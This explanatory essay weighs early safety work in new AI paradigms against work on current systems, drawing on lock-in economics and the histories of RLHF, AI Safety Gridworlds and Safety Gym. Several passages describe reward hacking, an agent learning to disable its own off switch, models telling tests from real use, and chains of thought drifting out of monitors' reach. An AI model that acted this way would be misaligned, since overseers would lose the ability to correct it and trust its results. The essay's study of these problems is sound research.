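# Whether alignment researchers should enter new AI paradigms early to shape their conventions

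## The choice between entering a new paradigm early and deepening current work

AI safety researchers look for ways to keep AI systems from causing harm. Many of them work on alignment, which means they try to make these systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Most experiments in the field use current systems, and the methods behind those systems change every few years. Each new method brings conventions about training, testing and design, which become hard to change once enough people rely on them.

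A researcher planning the coming year could therefore work on a method that only a few groups are trying out, while its conventions are still open and a good proposal might be adopted. If the method never leads the field, much of that work will lose its value. She could instead work on systems that companies have already deployed, where she can measure faults directly and a developer may use her fix within months, though the fix may not apply to the systems that come next. A team leader faces the same choice with several salaries, and a funder with a whole budget.

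A paradigm is a broad way of building AI systems. The leading one today is to pretrain a transformer on text and then train it further by reinforcement learning. A default is a design choice or practice that developers follow unless they have a reason not to. A default hardens when it becomes hard to change because tools, data and habits have come to depend on it. Early entry means doing safety research inside a new paradigm before its defaults have hardened, and current-systems work means safety research on the kind of AI systems that lead the field today. Carry-over is the share of a piece of safety work's value that survives a change of paradigm. For example, if a fraud detector kept three quarters of its usefulness on the next kind of system, its carry-over would be 75 per cent, while a tool built around a quirk of one architecture might have a carry-over near zero.

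### How the systems work

A transformer is a type of neural network, which is a program made of many simple, connected units arranged in layers. Data passes through the layers in order, and each layer turns what it receives into a more abstract description. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, gives the example of an image model whose first layers detect edges and whose deeper layers combine the edges into faces or objects. The transformer's distinguishing feature is its attention mechanism, which picks out the parts of the input that matter most at each point, such as the words that most affect a sentence's meaning. A transformer that generates text produces one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and runs through all its layers for each token.

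Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training. Developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between units, known as weights, to reduce the network's errors. A language model is trained mostly to predict the next token. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it produces a base model that has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for any particular task.

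Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The model attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempt, and the algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

A chain of thought is the text that a reasoning model writes for itself before it answers or acts. Bengio and colleagues illustrate its effect with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until ground and stays dry until drowned. A model without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube". A reasoning model listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared each with the clues, and chose the coffee bean. The text matters for safety because people and programs can read it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that information in a transformer can flow from later layers back to earlier ones only through the tokens the model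 has generated, so a long enough series of reasoning steps has to pass through the written text. Monitorability is how well a reader can detect misbehaviour from that text. It is never complete, since some relevant reasoning may stay inside the layers.

A training environment supplies a task, the tools to act on it and a grader that scores the result. For the research organisation Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and start-ups that build environments. In a common type of environment they describe, the model receives a software project with a bug and a set of failing tests. It can edit files and run code, and the grader checks whether the tests now pass. Interviewees worried most about reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the task was meant to require. For instance, a model might look up a later version of the project in which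 a programmer has already fixed the bug.

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an action will change a situation. Given an image of a table and the command to push a cup left, it might predict the next image. A planner can then compare the predicted results of several commands before a robot moves. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, a guide to analysing extreme risks from AI, observe that a better world model makes an agent generally more capable and can also make it less likely to cause unwanted side effects.

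### An example of a default

A few years ago, reinforcement learning usually relied on people, or on a program that had learned to imitate their preferences, to score a model's answers. Korbak and colleagues note that nearly all the pressure on a model then came from data that humans had written or judged. Developers of reasoning models now rely heavily on automatic checks of the outcome, such as whether a program passes its tests or a number is right. In a review of 2025 that Willison (2025) quotes, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called this kind of training the "de facto new major stage".

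The move to automatic outcome scoring may have reduced safety. A correct answer earns the reward however the model reached it, so this training does little to keep the chain of thought in readable language. Korbak and colleagues warn that the text could drift away from readable language as developers scale the training up. Developers adopted automatic scoring because it improved results in mathematics and code, and its effect on oversight was incidental. The transformer and pretraining did not change, so a default that affects safety can change within a paradigm as well as between paradigms.

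Laboratories have the most direct influence over this default, since they run the training and build many environments themselves. They also buy environments. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 news report that the AI developer Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. This spending gives tool builders influence too. Start-ups and data firms sell tasks with the grader included, and the company Prime Intellect runs a hub for environments that rely on its own software library. Anyone who publishes there starts from the library's definition of a grader.

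Benchmark authors can set the default way of scoring without selling anything. SWE-bench Verified, a test of how well models repair software, counts a repair as correct if the failing tests now pass and the other tests still do. Many early coding environments scored attempts the same way. A funder could pay for graders that no vendor has a commercial reason to build, or make publishing them a condition of a grant. Regulators could require developers to document how they score. Bengio and colleagues find that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some risk-management practices into law, although most practices remain voluntary.

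### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge explained why such interventions are hard to time. In a technology's early stages, he wrote, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it. By the time the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

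Croy (1996) explains the reasoning behind this in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. To avoid a harm, people must know that a technology will cause it while they are still able to change the technology, but they learn of the harm too late. In Collingridge's example, engineers could easily have changed the car's design in 1908, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the problems with lead in petrol. When later generations could see both, the car was very hard to change, because technologies come to depend on one another and changing one means changing many. A grader format could have the same problem on a smaller scale. In its first months, a few engineers could rewrite it in an afternoon, but they would not yet have evidence that it rewards cheating. By the time they do, thousands of tasks may depend on the format.

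Collingridge distrusted forecasts, but he did not conclude that control was hopeless. He advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where they can find a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. He also recommended keeping options open and managing entrenchment, his word for defaults becoming hard to change. Genus and Stirling complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with his arguments. Croy did engage with them, and found a gap. Making decisions easy to correct costs money, and someone who cannot predict the errors at all cannot say how much to spend on it. He thought ignorance comes in degrees. The electric car of 1990 was new, yet its consequences were much easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908. While knowledge is scarce, Croy would have developers pursue several designs and make sure some of them are easy to correct.

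Later experience supports this milder reading. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article reviewing some forty years of environmental and safety regulation, finds the tension between knowledge and control real and widespread but rejects the claim that it makes control impossible. Regulators did well when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, as when a new industrial process emitted a known pollutant. Some risks in a new AI paradigm are familiar in that sense. For example, training a system against an automatic score invites reward hacking, whatever the architecture. But the article also places diffuse and weakly defined technological capabilities among the hardest cases to manage, and that is a fair description of general-purpose AI.

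Bengio and colleagues describe a problem similar to Collingridge's, which they call the evidence dilemma. Because AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly, policymakers who wait may leave society exposed, while those who act too early may entrench measures that do not work. Researchers face the second danger too. An early entrant might establish a safety convention, learn two years later that it was the wrong one, and find it as hard to remove as any other default.

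### The case for early entry

Safety costs less when engineers design it in from the start than when they add it later. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that designers wrote many early Internet protocols without security in mind, and that people still bear large costs as a result. Sometimes adding safety late isn't feasible, and developers have to deploy without it. Hendrycks and Mazeika also cite an estimate that most safety-critical decisions occur early in a system's development.

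Early work can set precedents too. A good dataset or benchmark turns a vague aim into something a large community can work on, and a safety practice adopted early may become standard. One person's contribution also tends to matter more where few others are working, and a new paradigm has few safety researchers.

The Internet example shows convincingly that leaving security out did lasting harm. It is weaker evidence that a researcher at the time could have known which protections to propose or persuaded the designers to adopt them. The example is also selected in hindsight, since the early protocols that still cause harm are the ones that survived.

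### The case for current-systems work

Nobody knows what the next paradigm will be, so a researcher who wants to enter it early has to choose among candidates before the field does. If everyone abandons the method she chose, its conventions will protect no one, though some of what she learned may be useful elsewhere.

Today's AI systems already cause harm. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence runs to December 2025, document the use of these systems for scams, fraud, blackmail and making sexual images of people without their consent, although systematic data on how common these harms are remains thin. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers also use them in cyber operations. At least 700 million people were using the leading systems every week, so even a modest safeguard could reach many of them. Safety testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish tests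 from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Researchers can study that problem now in existing systems.

Much of this work may also carry over to a new paradigm. For instance, a test that measures only a system's behavior need not depend on how the system works inside.

Another drawback of entering early is that a skilled researcher who wants to study a new method's safety may end up helping to make it work, since new methods often perform poorly at first. Hendrycks and Mazeika emphasize building safety in early, but they advise safety researchers to avoid advancing general capabilities. They suggest leaving that to the rest of the community and using the results afterwards to study safety problems. An early entrant who followed this advice strictly could still build tests, graders and monitoring tools. But she might have to wait until the method worked well enough to be worth testing,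 and by then its defaults could have started to become difficult to change.

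## How to tell whether a default can still be changed

An early entrant can safely wait only if a method's defaults are slow to become difficult to change, and a default's age is a poor guide to that. Programmers can replace a ten-year-old file format in a week if only three programs read it, while a newer format with thousands of users may be impossible to replace. Much depends on the benefit each new user gets from making the same choice as earlier users, which economists have a simple model of.

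### Arthur's model of competing technologies

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur imagined two designs, A and B, that serve the same purpose. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, and each picks whichever design benefits them more at that moment. Half of them favour A and the other half B, but each design becomes more useful as more people adopt it, because its tools improve, its faults get fixed and more people know how to use it.

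An example with invented numbers shows how this leads to lock-in. Suppose that one kind of adopter gets 10 from design A and 8 from design B, that the other kind gets 8 from A and 10 from B, and that each earlier adopter of a design adds 0.1 to its payoff. At first everyone picks their own favourite, so the lead drifts at random. Eventually one design, say A, gets 21 adopters ahead. The next adopter who prefers B would gain 2.1 from A's extra users and lose only 2 by giving up B, so she picks A. Everyone after her also picks A, so its lead keeps growing.

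The choice closes once A leads by more than 20 adopters, which is the strength of the preference (2) divided by the benefit each adopter adds (0.1). If each adopter added only 0.05, A would need a lead of more than 40. If adopters added nothing, no lead would close the choice.

After that point, changing course gets steadily harder. When A leads by 60 adopters, its extra users give it an advantage of 6 points. An adopter who prefers B then needs an incentive of 4 points to choose it, since her own preference offsets the other 2. An adopter who prefers A needs 8. Each further adopter of A raises both amounts by 0.1 points.

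A small push has much more effect at the start. Without any push, each design has a 50 per cent chance of winning, and on average about 440 people adopt before either wins. If a sponsor adds 1 point to B's payoff from the beginning, people who prefer B switch to A only when A leads by more than 30, while people who prefer A switch to B once B leads by more than 10. B's chance of winning rises to 74 per cent. If the sponsor adds the same point when A already leads by 60, nobody changes their choice.

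Arthur concluded that small early events can decide which design wins, even when another would have served people better with equal development. This result depends on his basic model's assumption that the benefit of extra users never levels off. If it does level off, he noted, two designs can go on sharing a market. The model also assumes a long stream of small adopters, whereas AI has a few very large ones, so one laboratory's decision can create or erase a lead.

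### The light-water reactor and the dispute over lock-in

The economist Robin Cowan applied this theory to nuclear power in *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in* (1990). Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water cools the core and slows the neutrons. Cowan reported that engineers considered other designs better for civilian power, and he attributed light water's dominance to its early history. The US Navy wanted a compact reactor for submarines, chose light water and paid for years of development. When the government wanted a civilian power station quickly, the naval design was already available. American manufacturers then sold light-water plants at fixed prices, often at a loss, and learned from each one they built. By the time the makers of gas-cooled and heavy-water reactors were ready to compete, light water was too far ahead for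 them to catch up.

The navy was the first customer, and it needed a reactor that would fit inside a submarine. That requirement matters little on land, but the navy's choice still set the direction for electricity companies. Something similar could happen in AI if the first big buyer of a new kind of training task cared only about speed.

Nobody can rerun the history with equal spending on each design, so Cowan has to compare a mature technology with less developed ones. Light water also did not rule out other designs for every country. Canada kept building heavy-water reactors because its government was willing to pay for a separate design.

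The American economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubted that harmful lock-in was common. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) they re-examined its best-known example, the QWERTY keyboard, which had supposedly kept a faster layout by August Dvorak from being adopted. The main evidence for the Dvorak layout came from wartime navy tests in which Dvorak himself appeared to have been involved. A later test for a US government agency found no advantage in retraining typists to use it.

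In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis separated three situations that people tend to confuse. In the first, an early choice lasts and does no harm. In the second, people come to regret the choice, although it was reasonable given what they knew. In the third, people can see that another design is better and worth the cost of switching, but they still fail to switch. Liebowitz and Margolis counted only the third as a real failure, and they expected it to be rare because anyone who can organise a worthwhile switch stands to profit from it. For example, the owner of a better design can attract users by offering discounts, lending equipment or selling converters.

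This seems right about AI for faults that hurt performance. Developers adopted automatic outcome scoring quickly because it gave them better models. But a safety improvement often benefits people who will never pay the developer for it. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2022) reviews several economic models of this problem. In one, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, researchers have strong reasons to improve the dominant technology even when society would gain from maintaining an alternative, because whoever maintains it captures little of the benefit.

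An unsafe default may survive simply because changing it is nobody's job. In that case, a safety researcher with a few months to spare may find that the change takes little work and that no one has tried it.

### Evidence from AI research

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker argued that a research idea often wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whatever its merits. Neural networks are her main example. Researchers had worked out many of the key ideas by the 1980s, but the processors of the time ran them slowly. Graphics chips, developed for video games, turned out to be very good at the arithmetic involved. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team did comparable work with two ordinary processors and four graphics chips.

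The investment that followed paid for more data and for chips designed around neural networks. An idea that needs a different kind of arithmetic now starts at a large disadvantage. Hooker estimated that developing a new generation of chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years. Her argument is strongest for defaults close to the hardware, such as the operations inside a network's layers. It has little bearing on how a grader scores a coding task, because an engineer can change that without buying new hardware.

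Klinger and colleagues looked for signs of narrowing across the whole field. They downloaded 1.84 million papers posted on the preprint server arXiv up to August 2020 and picked out the AI papers by subject category and vocabulary. A program then sorted the words in the abstracts into 750 topics, and they discarded 193 that were too general or too hard to interpret.

The study measured the diversity of research topics in three ways. Balance captures how evenly research is spread over the topics. The Weitzman measure adds up how different the topics are from one another but ignores how much work each receives, so a field in which nearly everyone studies one topic can still score well if a few papers cover very different ones. The Rao-Stirling measure combines the two ideas by multiplying the shares of each pair of topics by the distance between them and adding up the results. Topics count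 as close if they often appear in the same papers. For two topics at a distance of 0.8, an even split scores 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.20, and a split of 90 to 10 scores about 0.07.

By the balance and Rao-Stirling measures, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and then stayed flat from 2017. The Weitzman measure rose more smoothly, with most of its growth coming earlier. Meanwhile the field was growing very fast, and 60 per cent of the AI papers dated from after 2018. The flattening mostly held up when Klinger and colleagues selected papers differently, used another program to find topics, or drew the same number of papers from each year. The data therefore show that AI research stopped broadening while it grew, but they don't show that it narrowed.

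They also repeatedly sampled 1,000 papers involving companies and 1,000 others, and the company papers were less diverse on every measure. A regression on 188 organisations, adjusted for how much each one published, gives weaker support. The estimated difference between companies and other organisations was not statistically significant in 13 of the regression's 18 versions. Some of the narrowest research profiles belonged to universities, including MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, although those estimates are very uncertain.

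The study's data end before today's reasoning models and agents. They also measure what people wrote about rather than how hard it would be for them to change. A field can concentrate on one method because it works and still be able to drop a particular convention within a month. The study gives a funder some reason to worry that alternatives have too little support, but a researcher who wants to know whether a particular default can still be changed has to look at what depends on it.

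### What hardens a default in AI

Shared code, such as a popular library's definition of a grader, is usually the first thing to depend on a default. Changing the library is easy, but its maintainers must persuade users to update or support both versions for years. Companies contribute much of this code. Klinger and colleagues found that topics related to source code and code-sharing sites were more common in company papers, and they suggest that releasing code encourages others to adopt the companies' techniques.

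Benchmarks make change harder in another way. A benchmark is useful mainly because people can compare new scores with old ones, and a new scoring rule breaks the comparison. Suppose its creators discover that some models pass by cheating. They can correct the rule, but someone must then rerun the older models or discard their results. Developers whose models did well under the old rule have little reason to help.

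Hardware takes the longest to replace because chips designed for one kind of computation stay in use for years. A laboratory won't consider a new architecture that runs at half the speed on existing chips unless it is much better in some other way.

Training data can preserve a default after developers have removed it from their code. If a company has collected a million records of agents at work and kept only the final scores, it would have to run the tasks again to find out how the agents earned them.

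Defaults can also spread from one model to another, because developers use existing models to write, select or grade the training data for later ones. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained six smaller models on about 800,000 examples prepared with the help of its reasoning model R1. Any habit in those examples, such as a way of setting out reasoning, could reach all six models without anyone deciding that it should. Removing the habit later means finding it in the data and retraining the models.

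These dependencies build up at different speeds, so a three-month-old default may already be in the data for the next big training run, while a two-year-old default may still exist in only one piece of code.

### The claim that three quarters of safety decisions come early

Advocates of early work sometimes estimate how soon a design becomes fixed. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite an estimate that about 75 per cent of safety-critical decisions are made early. It comes from *System Safety in Aircraft Acquisition*, a 1984 report for the US Department of Defense by F. Ronald Frola and C. O. Miller of the Logistics Management Institute.

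Other writers give different figures for much the same claim. Fleming and Leveson (2015), in *Including Safety during Early Development Phases of Future Air Traffic Management Concepts*, put the defence community's estimate at 70 to 80 per cent, and a diagram in their paper attributes a figure of 80 per cent to Frola and Miller. NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013) gives 70 to 90 per cent. The meaning of "early" also varies. Fleming and Leveson refer to early concept development, while NASA includes requirements definition and architectural design.

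Measuring such a share would require a list of design decisions, a rule for deciding which ones affect safety, and a date for each. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the figure an estimate and don't describe a count of this kind, and the same is true of Fleming and Leveson.

*Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of System Safety* (Jones, 1987), a naval officer's master's thesis, quotes Frola and Miller at length. The evidence in those passages is accident costs and case histories. Military aviation accidents and safety modifications cost more than $1 billion a year, and the accidents killed over 200 people. In one case, a safety engineer working on a modification to the B-52 bomber noticed that if a missile's front attachments released but the rear ones did not, part of the mounting would tear away from the wing. In another, an engineer found that a voltage loss in a helicopter's radar circuit would command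 the aircraft to fly at zero altitude, with no warning to the pilot. He checked two other aircraft that used the same system, and the military banned all of them from certain low-level missions until engineers had corrected the fault.

These cases show that safety engineers prevented accidents, but they are poor evidence that safety work has to come at the start. The B-52 had been in service for years when the engineer examined its modification, and the radar fault turned up in aircraft that were already flying.

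Jones could not work out whether such programmes paid for themselves, because contractors did not list safety as a separate cost. She did compare two fighters. The F/A-18, which had an extensive safety programme, had 7.07 serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours, against 18.42 for the older F-14 at the same stage. That fits the case for early safety work, but the F/A-18 was also newer and had different engines, so the safety programme may explain only part of the gap.

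Fleming and Leveson explain why the general idea could still be right. They argue that once the main design is settled, engineers can only make it safer by adding expensive backup parts or large margins. But early work is hard because the usual methods for finding hazards need design details that don't yet exist, so an early analysis tends to list causes such as "human error", which a designer can't act on. Their method starts from a rough description of who or what controls each part of the system. Analysts then ask what would happen if an instruction were missing, wrong, badly timed or cut short. A researcher could do the same with a new training method before anyone had built a large model with it.

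The 75 per cent figure should carry almost no weight in a decision about AI. It is an expert estimate about aircraft, which are designed once and then flown for decades, while AI developers train new models every few months and can revisit many choices each time. It also counts all decisions equally, however hard they are to reverse. Finally, it concerns the early development of a single system, and a paradigm contains many systems, so a team that plans safety into the next transformer before training begins follows the advice just as closely as a team that moves to a new architecture.

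### Questions to ask about a particular default

A researcher can learn more by picking one default and finding out what changing it would require. Suppose the grader in a popular library of coding environments returns only "pass" or "fail". She wants it to record the agent's commands as well, so that people can check for cheating afterwards.

*Who can change it?* The answer should be a person or a team. Here, the library's maintainers can change the default, and any laboratory that uses the library can alter its own copy. If the change needed a new chip, the researcher would also have to persuade a manufacturer and its largest customers, and she would have little chance of doing so. If she can't find anyone who has the authority to make the change, the default may have spread so widely that no single decision would change it.

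A researcher can find out how much work the change would take now by trying it on a copy of the library and recording the hours. She should also count the extra storage and computing, any loss in the model's performance, and the old results that would no longer be comparable. People who would rather not make the change are likely to give high estimates.

*How much harder would the change be after the next training run?* Developers settle much of their data and many of their environments before a large run, so the run is a better deadline than a calendar date. Suppose the library has 200 tasks today and two engineers could convert them in a week. By the end of the run, it has 5,000 tasks from a dozen suppliers, and the developer has a large store of training records with no commands in them. Converting the tasks would then take months, and nobody could recover the missing commands. The researcher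 can weigh the extra work and lost data from waiting against the chance that the method comes to nothing.

Some defaults do not get harder to change over time. If each laboratory rewrites its grading code for every run anyway, changing the default will take about as much work next year as it does now, so a researcher can wait for better evidence. Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct also applies to the change she proposes. A record of commands is easy to drop if it proves useless, but a complicated new scoring rule might not be.

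*Must rivals follow?* In Arthur's model, lock-in depends on how much each adopter gains from others making the same choice. A laboratory that keeps a record of commands loses nothing if its competitors don't, so it can go ahead alone, however many of them use the old grader. Limiting training to keep a model's chain of thought readable is different if the limit lowers the model's scores. A company that accepted the limit alone might lose customers, and could reasonably refuse until its rivals accepted it too or a regulator stepped in. A researcher can check whether a change lowers scores by training a small model with and without it, though a drop may appear only at full scale.

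## What became of safety work done for deep reinforcement learning

Between 2016 and 2019, some safety researchers bet on deep reinforcement learning, much as an early entrant bets on a new paradigm now, and enough time has passed to see how it turned out. Deep reinforcement learning, which uses reinforcement learning to train neural networks, often from scratch, was then producing many of AI's most impressive results. Its agents beat professional players at Go, StarCraft and Dota, and many researchers expected more powerful versions to lead to general AI. In the early 2020s, however, pretrained language models became the leading approach.

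Learning from human preferences, a method from safety work on deep reinforcement learning, became a standard step in training language models. Two sets of test environments from the same period, AI Safety Gridworlds and Safety Gym, had much less influence on how developers build these models.

### Learning from human preferences

A game supplies its own score, which developers can use as the reward. Nobody has a score for scrambling an egg, and a formula that only roughly describes the task invites reward hacking. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked people to compare attempts instead. Their method has three steps, which run at the same time:

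1. The agent acts in a game or simulator, and a program selects pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long. A person picks the better clip, calls them equal or says that she can't compare them.
2. A second neural network, called a reward model, learns to predict the person's choices. It gives each moment of a clip a number and adds the numbers up.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent to earn a high total from the reward model. As the agent's behaviour changes, it supplies new clips to compare.

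A formula connects the totals to the choices. If the reward model gives two clips totals of R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that a person will choose the first is

P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

For example, totals of 2 and 1 give the first clip a 73 per cent chance. If the person picks the second clip, the training algorithm lowers the first clip's total and raises the second's. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which reduces the 73 per cent to 71 and limits the effect of occasional mistakes.

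To test the method, the team hid the true reward from the agent. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons came close to agents trained on the true reward. On seven Atari games, agents trained with 5,500 comparisons had mixed results. In the driving game Enduro, people favoured any progress towards passing other cars, and the agent did better than one trained by a similar algorithm on the game's score. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level. The team also used 900 comparisons, gathered in under an hour, to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, a task with no obvious reward formula. The evidence is thin in places, since each test with real people was a single run and the team judged its own backflips.

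The low cost was probably as important as the performance. People took three to five seconds per comparison, so 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, against about $25 for the computing in an Atari run. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano recalled that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to had thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the method's usual name.)

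In one experiment, the team collected all the comparisons at the start of training, so the reward model had no examples of the agent's later behaviour. In the table-tennis game Pong, an agent trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same rally endlessly.

### The move to language models

The method reached language models because its inventors applied it to them. Christiano had a prototype by mid-2017, but it didn't look promising enough to develop further. His colleague Geoffrey Irving was more convinced that this research should be done with language, and in 2018 he started a larger team at OpenAI to pursue it.

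In 2019, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues published the team's first results in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They used about 5,000 human comparisons to train the language model GPT-2 to continue a text in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. For summarising, they used 60,000 comparisons, and the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source text. People still rated these summaries highly, possibly because they judged by simple rules of thumb, which would make this an early case of reward hacking against human judges.

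In 2022 Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the method to the much larger GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. Contractors wrote good answers for the model to imitate, then ranked several of the model's answers to train a reward model. The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. At equal size they preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent if GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. On one benchmark InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, though it did no better on measures of bias.

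OpenAI used preference training for ChatGPT, released in November 2022, and other large developers made preference training a standard step. It remains in use, but it was the leading method for only about three years before developers of reasoning models turned to automatic outcome scoring.

### AI Safety Gridworlds

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) introduced a set of small tests built at the AI company DeepMind. In each one, an agent moves one cell at a time on a board of at most ten by ten cells. The agent sees its reward but not a second score, which measures how well it does what the researchers want. In half of the eight problems the reward and the score differ, so an agent can earn a high reward and still do badly. In the other half they are identical, and the agent faces some other difficulty, such as a lava lake that shifts by one cell after training.

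The off-switch environment shows why the hidden score is useful. The agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step. On the direct route, one cell has a 50 per cent chance of stopping the agent until the episode ends at step 100. A button off the route disables this mechanism. With invented distances of 10 steps for the direct route and 15 for the detour past the button, the direct route averages −30 points (40 half the time, −100 the other half), while the detour always earns 35. Ordinary training therefore teaches the agent to disable its own off switch. The hidden score counts only episodes without an interruption, so the direct route scores 40, more than the detour's 35.

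Leike and colleagues trained two leading algorithms of the time for a million steps in each environment. Both learned to earn the visible reward fairly well but did poorly on the hidden score where that score differed from the reward. The researchers expected this, since neither algorithm had any way to learn what the hidden score measured. They hoped others would find general solutions and noted that each hidden score applied only to its own environment.

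More than eight years later, *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converted the environments into text and tested four language models on them. The prompts included the board and the available moves but not the goal or the rewards. In one environment, a boat race, the agent earns points for entering arrow cells in the right direction. GPT-5-mini ended up repeatedly stepping on and off a single arrow, which earned points without completing a lap. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a reasoning model, worked out the course and finished laps, with a hidden score of 48. A version of Qwen without the reasoning training scored −9, which rose to 22 when the researchers told it to complete laps.

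Some of the other scores are easy to misread. In the absent-supervisor environment, a shortcut crosses a cell that carries a 30-point penalty. The hidden score always includes the penalty, but the visible reward includes it only when a supervisor is present, which is half the time. An agent that crossed the cell once in every episode, supervised or not, would therefore show a gap of about 15 points between the two. GPT-5-mini's gap was 14.7, and Çağatan and Zhao confirm that all four models took the shortcut whether or not a supervisor was present. Nobody had told the models that the cell was harmful, so the gap is poor evidence that they behave well only under supervision, which is the fault this environment was designed to catch. Similarly, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well in the off-switch environment because it mistook the interruption cell for an object to collect and walked into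 it.

Çağatan and Zhao also used reinforcement learning to train smaller models on the environments. The visible reward rose, but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell. This is stronger evidence of reward hacking because the training directly optimized the visible reward.

The gridworlds partly carried over to language models. A hidden score is still a good way to detect reward hacking, and testers still worry about systems that behave differently under supervision. But researchers had to rewrite the boards as text, and the results are harder to interpret because a language model already associates meanings with the symbols.

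### Safety Gym

Safety Gym depended on a forecast about how training would change. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei predicted that simulators would prove inadequate for tasks involving people or very complex systems, and that developers would start training agents directly in the real world, where trial and error could injure someone. OpenAI's post announcing the software, *Safety Gym* (2019), gave the example of a self-driving car that could learn to avoid accidents without having to experience them.

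The suite has 18 environments in which a simulated robot goes to a target, presses buttons or pushes a box while avoiding hazards. Another nine simpler environments, without hazards, help researchers debug their code. Each unsafe contact adds to a cost, which the software records separately from the reward. The agent should earn as much reward as possible while keeping its average cost per episode below a limit. If designers combined reward and cost in one score, they would have to guess how many points to deduct for a collision. Too small a penalty would leave the agent unsafe, and too large a penalty might stop it from learning anything.

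One solution is to raise the penalty during training when the agent exceeds the limit and lower it when the agent is within it. Ray and colleagues added this to PPO, a widely used algorithm, and compared it with ordinary PPO, which ignored the costs. The adjustable penalty removed 97 per cent of the excess cost, but the agent earned only 24 per cent as much reward. CPO, an algorithm designed for safety limits, kept 78 per cent of the reward but removed only 41 per cent of the excess cost. These figures are averages over all 18 environments, with three runs in each.

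The forecast did not fit the systems that came to lead the field. Developers train language-model agents mostly in software environments, where avoiding pillars and fragile vases is not the main problem. OpenAI stopped updating Safety Gym, and SourcePulse's index entry for the code, *safety-gym*, lists it as an archive with 591 GitHub stars (user bookmarks), a weak measure of research use. In 2023 a group at Peking University released a successor, Safety-Gymnasium, for researchers who still study reinforcement learning with safety limits. The work remained somewhat useful in that specialty, but it did not set a default for language models.

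### Why preference learning carried over

Preference learning could be used to train many kinds of system because a reward model can learn from any two outputs that a person can compare, whether they are clips of a robot or paragraphs of text. The safety environments contained particular robots, boards and moves, so a new kind of agent could not use them without extra work.

The method also solved a problem that developers wanted to solve anyway. A company with a chatbot wants clear, polite answers but can't write a formula for them. Customers noticed the improvement immediately, whereas no product depended on a good score in a gridworld.

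The researchers who invented reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) kept working on it for years. They built the software to run it on language models while OpenAI was still developing GPT-2, long before those models led the field. In effect, they entered a new paradigm early for a second time, with a method they had already tested. Christiano had also wanted to build on RLHF with iterated amplification, in which people use AI help to judge work too hard for them to judge alone. Developers adopted RLHF much more widely than this extension, which suggests that commercial value strongly influenced what survived.

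One success isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations, since preference learning had all of these advantages at once. It also isn't enough to estimate how often early work survives. Even if these three efforts were a random sample, which they are not, one success in three would be compatible with a true success rate from about 1 to 91 per cent. The case does show that safety researchers can produce a method in one paradigm and make it a default in the next. It also suggests that researchers who enter early should choose methods that assume little about the system, and should expect to move those methods to the next paradigm themselves.

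### The dispute over whether preference learning sped up AI

A method that makes AI more useful also attracts money and people to AI. Critics argue that RLHF sped up the development of dangerous systems and that this harm may have outweighed the benefit to safety.

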